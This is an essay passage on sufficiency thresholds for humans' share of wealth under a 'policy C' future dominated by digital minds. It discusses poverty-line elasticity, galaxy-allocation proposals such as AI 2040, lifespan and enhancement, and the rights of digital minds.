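The extreme poverty line has an elasticity of 0 only if the World Bank does not revise it. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the Bank set the line at $3.00 by taking the median of the national lines of 23 low-income countries, which was Burkina Faso's $3.04, and rounding it to the nearest ten cents. The previous line was $2.15, and the increase of about 40% was much more than prices alone would explain.

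The Bank denies that it has become more ambitious. In a post, World Bank economists attribute most of the increase to better surveys, mainly in West Africa, which now record more of what households consume. When measured consumption rises, countries raise their poverty lines to match. But the Bank accepts that its lines for middle-income countries, now $4.20 and $8.30, partly reflect higher standards for what counts as poor.

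Moatsos (2025), in *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again*, complains that the Bank has updated its poverty line twice since its own commission on global poverty advised leaving it unchanged until 2030. Each change of method also makes elasticity harder to estimate, because it is harder to tell whether the standard itself has changed or only the way it is measured.

Some economists want to add a second, much higher poverty line that is also the same everywhere. Pritchett and Viarengo regard the $3.00 line as the lowest plausible threshold rather than a full measure of poverty. *Raising the Bar* (2025) proposes an upper line between $19 and $40 a day, where further income adds so little to material well-being that a poverty measure can treat the gain as zero. The top of that range is about $14,600 a year. Policy C would cover that amount after roughly 10,000-fold growth if the line could stay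 fixed.

### How official standards have changed over time

Ravallion and Chen assume that as a country grows richer, its threshold changes in the same way that thresholds differ between poorer and richer countries at one moment. Those differences don't show that it will, and the historical record is mixed.

In postwar Britain, poverty had almost disappeared by a fixed standard but not by a moving one. Sen recounts that researchers in York, who kept to an old standard based on nutrition and other basic requirements, found that working-class poverty had fallen from 31% in 1936 to under 3% in 1951. Townsend set the poverty line 40% above the basic rate of state assistance, plus rent, and counted one in seven Britons as poor in 1960.

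Many British researchers later used the benefit rate as the poverty line. That rate doubled in real terms between 1948 and 1975, and Sen notes that it rose faster than average income, so its elasticity with respect to average income was above 1 over those years. In China, the official line didn't rise in real terms for more than twenty years while average income quadrupled. The government raised it in 2009. Chen and Ravallion later found that China's successive official lines had, overall, risen with average income but less than proportionally.

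Sen warns against treating a benefit rate as a measure of need. Governments set benefits partly by what they can afford and which groups they want to please. If the rate defined what counted as poverty, a government could reduce poverty by cutting benefits and would increase it by raising them. Likewise, if the yearly payment to humans under the split defined what was enough for them, whoever controlled the payment could halve it and still report that every human had enough.

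### How much people say they need

Surveys avoid some of these political pressures. Researchers ask people what minimum income they would need to make ends meet, then see how the answers vary with average income. Ravallion and Chen cite two estimates of this elasticity: about 0.6 for the United States (Kilpatrick 1973) and 0.51 for eight European countries (Hagenaars and van Praag 1985). When average income doubles, the stated minimum therefore rises by about 52% on the American estimate and 42% on the European one.

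These estimates are decades old, but they are close to the 0.655 that Ravallion and Chen found in a different kind of data from much poorer countries. Other surveys of this type have also generally found elasticities between 0 and 1. The US National Research Council proposed tying the country's poverty line to median spending on food, clothing and shelter. Because these goods are necessities, spending on them rises more slowly than income, so the poverty line would probably have done so too.

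The agreement is encouraging, but it covers a narrow range of incomes. The national poverty lines in Ravallion and Chen's data run from $1.25 to $9 a day. Policy C concerns growth by factors of thousands or billions, and nobody has surveyed a population that rich about how much it needs.

### From the elasticity to the human share

Suppose that total wealth grows G-fold, the number of humans stays the same, and the threshold elasticity is a constant e. The cost of keeping one human at the threshold then grows G^e-fold, while the total that has to cover it grows G-fold. The required share, Nc/W, therefore becomes

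(Nc/W) × G^(e − 1).

If wealth grows 10,000-fold and the threshold's elasticity with respect to wealth is 0.6, the threshold rises about 250-fold and the required share falls to 2.5% of its starting value. If the elasticity is 1, the required share stays the same.

The growth needed for policy C to give humans enough is much more sensitive to e. The table starts from a threshold of $14,500 a year. Providing that much to everyone would take all of today's output.

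| Elasticity | Threshold after 10,000-fold growth | Required share after 10,000-fold growth | Growth at which 0.01% is enough | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.01% | 10,000-fold | 35 |
| 0.5 | 100 times higher | 1% | 100 million-fold | 70 |
| 0.6 | about 250 times higher | 2.5% | 10 billion-fold | 88 |
| 0.8 | about 1,600 times higher | 16% | 10^20-fold | 176 |
| 1 | 10,000 times higher | 100% | never | never |

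With an elasticity of e, the wait is 1/(1 − e) times as long as with a fixed threshold, so an elasticity of 0.6 makes it two and a half times as long. That is tolerable if growth can continue for that long. By Shulman's figures for sunlight, the Sun's total output is nearly 30 trillion times the energy people use today. Growth of 10 billion-fold could fit within that limit, but growth of 10^20-fold would also require each unit of energy to produce millions of times as much value.

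Even assuming that e is constant may make policy C look better than it should. In Ravallion and Chen's formula, the fixed $0.60 becomes negligible as a country gets richer, so the elasticity approaches 1 and the line approaches a third of average income. In a society where people consume $10 a day on average, the line is $3.93, or 39% of the average. After 10,000-fold growth, it is 33%, so the required share falls by only about 15%. With a constant elasticity of 0.6, it would fall by 97.5%.

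Both versions look reasonable within the range of observed incomes. The formula predicts developing countries' poverty lines better than the smooth curves Ravallion and Chen tried, but that doesn't make it reliable at $100,000 a day. The evidence supports an elasticity between 0 and 1 for modest growth, but it can't show whether the required share eventually becomes tiny or levels off at a third.

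### Whose wealth counts

In the table, the threshold rises with total wealth. The surveys and poverty lines instead relate it to average income within a country, where everyone is human. Once digital minds own nearly everything, total wealth no longer tracks average human income, and it matters a great deal which of the two humans respond to.

Keep the elasticity at 0.6 and the threshold at $14,500 today. Three comparison groups then give very different answers:

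| Whose income sets the standard | Growth at which 0.01% is enough |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 10,000-fold |
| Humans and digital minds, with 100 digital minds per human | about 10 million-fold |
| Humans as they would be if they owned everything | 10 billion-fold |

If people compare themselves only with other humans, their threshold doesn't move under policy C, because average human income is the same after 10,000-fold growth as it is now. If they compare themselves with all minds, the average is higher, though the number of digital minds limits the increase. The last row would apply to people who judged their lives by what humanity could have had under policy A.

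Suppose the line is fully proportional, so that enough means half the average income. If only humans count toward that average, the average human always has enough, even if all humans together receive a millionth of the wealth and are starving. So a relative standard restricted to humans also needs an absolute floor, for the reason Sen gives with the Dutch famine. If digital minds count too, under policy C the average human has enough only if there are at least about 5,000 digital minds per human, however much the economy grows. With 100 per human, the average human would have about 1% of the overall average income forever.

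Copying digital minds would leave each of them with less, which lowers average income and with it the human threshold. It is odd that this should help humans reach their threshold, since they would be no better off. This suggests that average income is only a stand-in for whatever makes a rich society expensive to live in, and that it stops tracking this when the population can multiply at will.

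Ravallion and Chen use the country of residence as the comparison group and admit that this is open to question. They describe a study from Malawi, one of the few of very poor people, in which the benefits of having better-off friends and neighbours outweighed the pain of comparison. At higher incomes, the pain outweighed the benefits. Humans under policy C could experience both effects, gaining from medicine and other goods that digital minds invent while resenting how little of the wealth is theirs.

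For Sen, the relevant comparison group is the community in which a person has to be able to appear without shame and take part. Peacock, who examines how Smith, Townsend and Sen use the idea of community, argues that Sen's view leaves room for the "affluent poor", people who have plenty by ordinary standards but are still poor in capabilities. A human with $1.2 million a year could be one of them if taking part in public life required goods priced at what digital minds can pay. This would be much less likely if humans had flourishing communities of their own.

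But some of the harms don't depend on whom people compare themselves with. A family without a car suffers from a bad bus service even if it doesn't envy families with cars. Similarly, if courts, banks and landlords came to work at the speed of digital minds, a human might need constant help from an AI agent just to sign a lease or dispute a bill. Digital minds could also bid up the price of land and energy, which humans need. Keeping the two societies apart socially wouldn't prevent any of this as long as they shared an economy.

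### When beliefs change and when needs change

A richer country may have a higher poverty line because the same capabilities cost more there, or because its citizens have adopted a more generous idea of what poverty is. *Welfare-Consistent Global Poverty Measures* (Ravallion and Chen, 2017) describes distinguishing these explanations as a deep identification problem, so it sets bounds. The lower bound is a fixed absolute line. The upper bound is a weakly relative line, on the assumption that the differences between countries' lines come from comparisons of income.

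These bounds imply very different divisions of wealth. After 10,000-fold growth from $10 a day, the share needed to meet a fixed line falls to one ten-thousandth of the original. If the 2011 formula is the upper bound, the share needed is still 85% of the original.

People adapt to what they have, which might seem to favour the lower bound. A household that buys a dishwasher may soon be unable to imagine life without one and will name a higher minimum income in the next survey, although it would lose only the time the machine saves if it broke. If answers rise with income merely through habit, an elasticity of 0.6 measures how fast people get used to comfort. A society that promised to give everyone what they thought they needed would then never finish, and sufficiency would lose its main advantage over theories that always require more.

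Adaptation can also make people underestimate what they need. A parent in 1700 who expected to bury several children might have considered that an ordinary life. Parents who now consider vaccines a necessity do so because they know those deaths are avoidable, not because wealth has spoiled them. If habit discredits the high answers that rich people give, it equally discredits the low answers of people who have never had much, including anyone alive today who is asked what humans would need in a vastly richer world. So adaptation is a reason to distrust surveys of need, but it doesn't justify freezing the threshold at its present level.

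Sen's approach doesn't rely on these attitudes. Sen observes that a grumbling rich man may be less happy than a contented peasant but still has a higher standard of living. To find out whether the threshold has risen, we can imagine someone whose income stays the same while everyone else's grows, and ask what that person can no longer do. The threshold has risen for the child who can't keep up at school without a television, but not for a neighbour who merely wants a bigger one, because that neighbour can still do everything they could before.

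By this test, much of what digital minds might do with their wealth would not raise the human threshold. A trillion minds enjoying virtual worlds that no human sees would not make it harder for any human to eat, learn or keep their friends. If humans needed expensive equipment to take part in the economy, the threshold would rise, but probably by a fixed amount rather than in proportion to total wealth. The elasticity would then fall towards zero as wealth grew, and the lower rows of the table would be far too pessimistic.

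The test works less well for things that nobody could do before. When the smallpox vaccine was new, people who couldn't get it were no worse off than their grandparents. Most of us would still say they lacked something they needed. If that is right, a new possibility can raise the threshold even when no custom has changed and nobody has lost an ability. Vaccines are cheap, so their effect on the human share is negligible. The effect would not be negligible for a treatment that added years of healthy life for as long as someone kept paying for it.

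## Scenarios of vast wealth and very long lives

Healthy years may be the good that is hardest to have enough of. Surveys of need can't show how many years people would want, because nobody is known to have lived past 122. Since late 2025, writers on AI have been arguing about the closely related question of whether people who own very little would have grounds for complaint in an economy that includes whole galaxies.

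### A moon beside a galaxy

Much of the debate responds to an essay on capital in the 22nd century by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They think Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless governments redistribute it was wrong about the past but may turn out to be right about the future. Until now, machines have needed workers, so as capital accumulated, labour became scarcer relative to it and wages rose. If AI and robots can replace workers completely, this check on concentration disappears and all income goes to owners of capital.

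Early differences in wealth would then persist, and differences in returns would widen them. Suppose one person has $1 billion that grows by 30% a year and another has $1 million that grows by 25%. The first person starts out 1,000 times as rich and is about 7,000 times as rich after fifty years. Trammell and Patel favour heavy taxes on wealth, and Patel has since stressed that the inequality itself is the problem, even if nobody is poor.

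This prospect inspired a Silicon Valley meme about having only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass". The writer Scott Alexander replied in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that the people spreading it were mostly well off already and would be fine even if a few oligarchs captured everything. He joked that the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of the galaxies of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, since Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

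After many readers objected, Alexander set out the argument more carefully in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if charity and government together redistributed 1% of wealth, or 0.0001% after millionfold growth. In the United States, about 2% of income already goes to others through charity and about 25% through government.

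Alexander's calculation applies the Nc/W condition with the threshold fixed at today's standard of living. Policy C gives humans 0.01%. That is a hundredth of the share the calculation requires after 100-fold growth, but a hundred times the share it requires after millionfold growth. Alexander concedes that workers in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time before the economy has grown that much.

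The moon is for people who start with nothing, and those with savings might get much more. The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion, and about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. If those galaxies were divided in proportion to today's wealth, someone with $25,000 would get a whole galaxy.

Others have defended even the most extreme inequality. They argue that someone with a million dollars and a nice apartment has no reason to mind that somebody else owns the Andromeda galaxy, since it is hard to see what the owner would do with it. This is Frankfurt's view applied on a very large scale. They add the condition that the political order must be stable enough for the person to enjoy the apartment in peace.

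### Whether small owners could keep what they have

That condition is hard to meet. Alexander points out in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that cheap AI labour removes a major reason for governments to serve their citizens, so the future may have less redistribution than the present. If so, the 25% that Americans now redistribute through government is poor evidence that 1% would be easy to reach later.

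*On Owning Galaxies* takes a more radical position and attributes the whole debate to "a huge lack of imagination". It disputes the assumption that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that people could therefore one day exchange AI shares for moons and galaxies. Defenders reply that if companies get AI to follow their published rules, the AI will probably uphold existing law, including property law.

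*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic about institutions. It defends markets and democracy for the far future, and argues that democratic governments could still commit to peaceful redistribution and correct their mistakes. A small share would be much safer in such a world, because people who turned out to have too little could vote for more. But humans would lose that protection if digital minds could vote and outnumbered them.

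### Dying sooner with a smaller share

A more troubling objection to the moon argument is that it treats wealth only as luxury, when wealth may also buy years of life. As far as anyone knows, the usable energy within reach is finite, and everything that lives uses some of it up. Suppose a few people take 99% of it. If years of life scale with energy, everyone else lives 1% as long as they could have, perhaps 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. That is still a very long time, but at the end of it people would watch their families die of a shortage that the largest owners had caused.

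Extra years of life differ from extra luxuries, because a second century of good health might be as valuable as the first, while a second mansion adds little. But energy limits how long a person can live only if they use up nearly all the energy they have, and even a moon supplies a great deal of it.

A moon the size of Earth's, with sunlight as strong as Earth's, would receive about 1.3 × 10^16 watts. The more generous British standard of living takes about 5,230 watts per person. If one person owned the moon and could store the sunlight without loss, four years of it would support them at that standard for 10 trillion years. If storage lost 99.9% of the energy, they would need 4,000 years of sunlight, which is still a very short time compared with the life of a star.

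So a person with ordinary habits could live about as long as the owner of a galaxy, unless something other than a lack of energy killed them first. They would need a small, secure flow of energy for as long as the economy lasted, and a large stock would not lengthen their life.

The objection is much stronger for people who live as software. Someone who thought a million times faster would probably use about a million times as much energy. For them, years of experience do scale with energy, so a person with 1% of the energy gets about 1% of the experience. Distant property would also be useful to them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of a man on Earth who makes a deal with someone in Andromeda to run copies of him there.

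### Whether anyone can have enough years

How bad it is to get 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion depends on how additional years count.

| How added years count | Value of 100 billion years, as a share of the value of 10 trillion |
|---|---|
| Each year counts alike | 1% |
| Each tenfold increase counts alike, starting from one year | 85% |
| Years count fully up to 1,000 and not at all after that | 100% |

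One reason to count each year alike is that a good year at 70 seems worth as much as a good year at 30. Most people who say that eighty or ninety years are enough are thinking of lives that end in frailty, so a cure for ageing would remove much of their reason for saying so. Crisp's intuition that about eighty years are enough for any being is harder to dismiss this way, because it is about good years.

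Additional years may count for less as they accumulate, partly because a human brain can store only so much. Someone who lived for a million years with a brain like ours would have forgotten nearly all of it, and might have little more connection to their early life than to a stranger's. They could still enjoy each day, but people also want long lives so they can finish what they have begun and see their children grow up, and these aims don't need a trillion years. A larger memory would help, so the value of a very long life depends on enhancement.

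If each year does count equally, no length of life is enough, and sufficiency can't set a threshold for it. But this view gives humans little help against policy C, because an extra year is worth the same to someone who has lived 100 billion years as to anyone else, including a digital mind. With Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical energy figures, the energy for one more human year could provide 120 years of digital life. Anyone who wanted to maximise good years would give the energy to the digital mind.

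To resist this, the human has to say that it is unfair for others to live longer. That is a complaint about equality, and it may be a good one, but a sufficientarian who holds the negative thesis can't make it.

A sufficientarian could instead ask whether people have enough at each moment. Someone about to die because they have run out of energy lacks something essential, however long they have lived. By this standard, nobody would have enough permanently unless energy were unlimited. The dying person's claim to more energy would be strongest if a neighbour used spare energy for decoration.

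Judging whole lives gives a more sensible result when not everyone can be saved. In health care, the fair-innings argument holds that a person who has had a reasonable span of life has a weaker claim to scarce treatment than someone who hasn't. On this view, a day-old digital mind whose maker was about to delete it would have a stronger claim to energy than a human who had lived for a billion years. Few people would call the human's life too short, even though the death would still be a loss.

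The best threshold for lifespan is therefore probably a very long life by present standards, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years, with protection against preventable death for as long as that protection is inexpensive. In an economy whose wealth includes galaxies, a tiny human share could pay for both many times over.

### Enhancement and the option to become posthuman

The first of Bostrom and Shulman's three minimum levels includes the option to develop beyond present human capacities. Whether people can have enough of this depends on whether the option means access to enhancement or a particular level of enhancement.

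If everyone can afford a cure for ageing, a better memory and sharper reasoning, access to them is complete, and people who prefer to stay as they are also have enough. This fits Huseby's view that people can have all the autonomy they need.

Enhancement has no obvious limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A mind that used energy at a million times that rate would need 20 million watts, and a person might then want one that used a million times more than that. If the energy supply grew to a million times the Earth's energy budget, policy C would give each human 100 million watts. That would be enough for the first mind, but only 1/200,000 of what the second would need.

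A person who became software might also need less wealth to have enough, as long as they didn't speed up or expand.

Competition is the greatest difficulty. If almost everyone upgraded, people who didn't might be unable to follow a court case or understand the news. Enhancement would then be a positional good, and the sufficiency threshold would rise as others upgraded further. An AI adviser that explained things at a human pace might remove much of the disadvantage, and would cost far less than matching every upgrade. It would be less help to someone who wanted to contribute to physics or government as an equal.

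### How AI 2040 would divide the galaxies

*AI 2040*, a recent scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a method for allocating space. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. It puts the chance of this plan or something like it at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo.

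People in the scenario are rich long before anyone reaches a galaxy. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and a citizen's dividend supports the rest. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who did some of the writing, reports that the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. It rises because the government pegs it to the production of computing power, so it is a claim to a share of output and would keep rising long after everyone had enough.

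The galaxies appear in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander explains that the forecasters took this material out of the main text because they worried that talk of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. In the scenario, everyone receives claims to resources in space, which they may sell. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post that announced the scenario, calculates that each person's claim has an expected value of a ten-billionth of everything within reach. That is about two galaxies, and 100,000 times the quadrillionth that Bostrom and Shulman suggest as a minimum.

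The plan starts with equality among humans, but sales can undo it. Rich people can use their assets on Earth to buy other people's claims to galaxies, so the distribution of wealth just before superintelligence could permanently determine how the galaxies are divided. The epilogue treats this as tolerable because even the poorest would be rich by 2026 standards.

The reader who made the estimate doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, but that depends on the price. At $6,000 a claim, a tenth of the world's assets today would buy every claim, and many poor people today would accept that price. People with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would have much less reason to accept it. A generous minimum paid before the claims go on sale would therefore do a lot to keep ownership broad.

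Owners of small shares would also need protection across enormous distances. The space supplement suggests sending a superintelligent "nightwatchman" with every probe to stop colonists from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought develops the idea and argues that punishment can't work if news of a conquest takes millions of years to arrive. It also points out that a badly designed code would be very hard to correct, and that identical nightwatchmen would share the same bugs. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

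In reply to comments, one of the scenario's authors says that in practice people should mostly hand such questions to AIs that are good enough at philosophy, and that the epilogue sketches what a solution might look like. This makes the allocation less of a fixed proposal, but it leaves open what those AIs would initially count as enough.

### Shares that nobody can sell

Critics of the epilogue objected in July 2026 that a permanent underclass is unacceptable however rich it is. They rely heavily on the lifespan objection, which is that 1,000 galaxies hold about 1,000 times as much usable energy as one, so unequal shares of galaxies mean unequal lifespans. They also argue that if people expect shares of wealth to be fixed when superintelligence arrives, they will take reckless risks to get rich first and may oppose safety measures that delay their gains. The supplement raises a similar concern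 about people competing for position.

One proposed remedy is to make each person's share inalienable, so that nobody can sell it, borrow against it or lease it for a thousand years. The law already prevents people from selling themselves into slavery and Americans from signing over their Social Security benefits. Russia's voucher privatisation in the 1990s shows the danger of letting people sell such shares. Ordinary citizens received claims to state companies, many sold them cheaply, and control passed to a small group.

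Sufficiency does not require a full ban on sales. It would be enough to ensure that people cannot sell or otherwise lose the part of their share that secures a good and very long life, and to let them sell the rest. A moon that its owner could not lose would protect them better than two galaxies they could gamble away. The critics would reply that no part of a share is surplus if every part extends life, so the choice between a full and a partial ban depends on whether some length of life is enough.

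The other remedy is to allocate most of the universe later. Society might divide up everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000 light-years to a later process. A sphere ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume, so nearly everything would remain unallocated. The supplement considers releasing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

*Carving up the future* gives a historical reason for patience. Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, before they had maps or agreed that Columbus had found a new continent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* likewise recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

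Delaying the full division of wealth suits a sufficientarian who isn't sure where the threshold lies, because society can later increase a share that turns out to be too small. However, later rounds of division would reward anyone who had made many copies of themselves in the meantime. One suggested fix is to count all copies of a person as one person. This would stop the abuse, but if each copy has its own experiences, a thousand copies would have to share one person's claim to a good life.

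### Reserving a place instead of an amount

The Earth–Cosmos Binary, a proposal from Seth Baum and Andrea Owe, would reserve Earth and its vicinity for existing life. It defines what is reserved by location rather than by a threshold or a percentage.

Policy C applied to the Sun's whole output would give humans about 200,000 times as much energy as falls on Earth. The reservation would still be ample by present standards, since Earth could sustain a million watts per person, roughly 190 times what the British standard requires.

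Reserving a place for humans has some advantages over giving them money. If digital minds couldn't buy land on Earth, they couldn't bid up its price or crowd out the people and animals who live there. Humans would also keep the rivers, cities and graves they care about, which no income could replace. And nobody would have to calculate a fair percentage of an economy whose size is unknown.

But the reservation, like policy C, guarantees nothing to any individual, and it doesn't grow if the human population does. The Sun is also brightening and will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. People who wanted to live longer than that, or to become something that Earth couldn't support, would need a claim to resources elsewhere. A reserved Earth would therefore work better alongside a minimum for each person than in place of one.

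### When the larger owners are digital minds

Most of these disputes are about inequality among humans. In them, the owner of Andromeda is a trillionaire who can't find a use for it, and one of the strongest complaints is that nearly all of the galaxy would go to waste. That complaint no longer applies if digital minds live there. A star like the Sun could support about 10^25 of them if each needed 1/120 of the energy in the British standard. Giving humans an extra galaxy would then deprive other individuals of their lives, or of the chance to exist.

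The comparison between rich and poor may also reverse. Each of those digital minds would have about 44 watts, and a human who owned a moon would have about 300 trillion times as much, although digital minds as a group would own almost everything. An egalitarian who objected to the trillionaire on behalf of the moon owner would now have to object to the moon owner. If each galaxy had only a few enormous digital minds, the human would be poorer again, so the egalitarian's complaint depends on how many minds share the wealth and what each needs.

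The lifespan objection applies to digital minds at least as strongly as to humans. A digital mind whose owner deletes it after a week dies for lack of energy, as a human would after 100 billion years, but it has lived for far less time. If a smaller share is unjust because it shortens lives, then giving every claim to humans and none to digital minds requires a very good reason.

AI 2040 divides the claims among humans. According to readers who discuss its epilogue, it also has rules against slavery and torture, which would protect whoever lives in the galaxies from the worst treatment. But a mind could be free from both yet own nothing and have no protection against deletion. The plan resembles the treaty between Spain and Portugal, which divided lands whose inhabitants had no part in the negotiations. Forethought's list of ways to improve the long-run future includes working out what rights,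 if any, AIs should have.

If digital minds could own property, the division might change without anyone choosing it. They would probably be better investors than humans and could reinvest nearly everything they earned. If they started with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 30% a year while human wealth grew by 25%, they would own half of all wealth after about 117 years and 99.99% after about 350. Ordinary saving and trade would then have moved the world from something close to policy A to the percentages of policy C. The human share would keep shrinking after that, because no rule would stop it at 0.01%.
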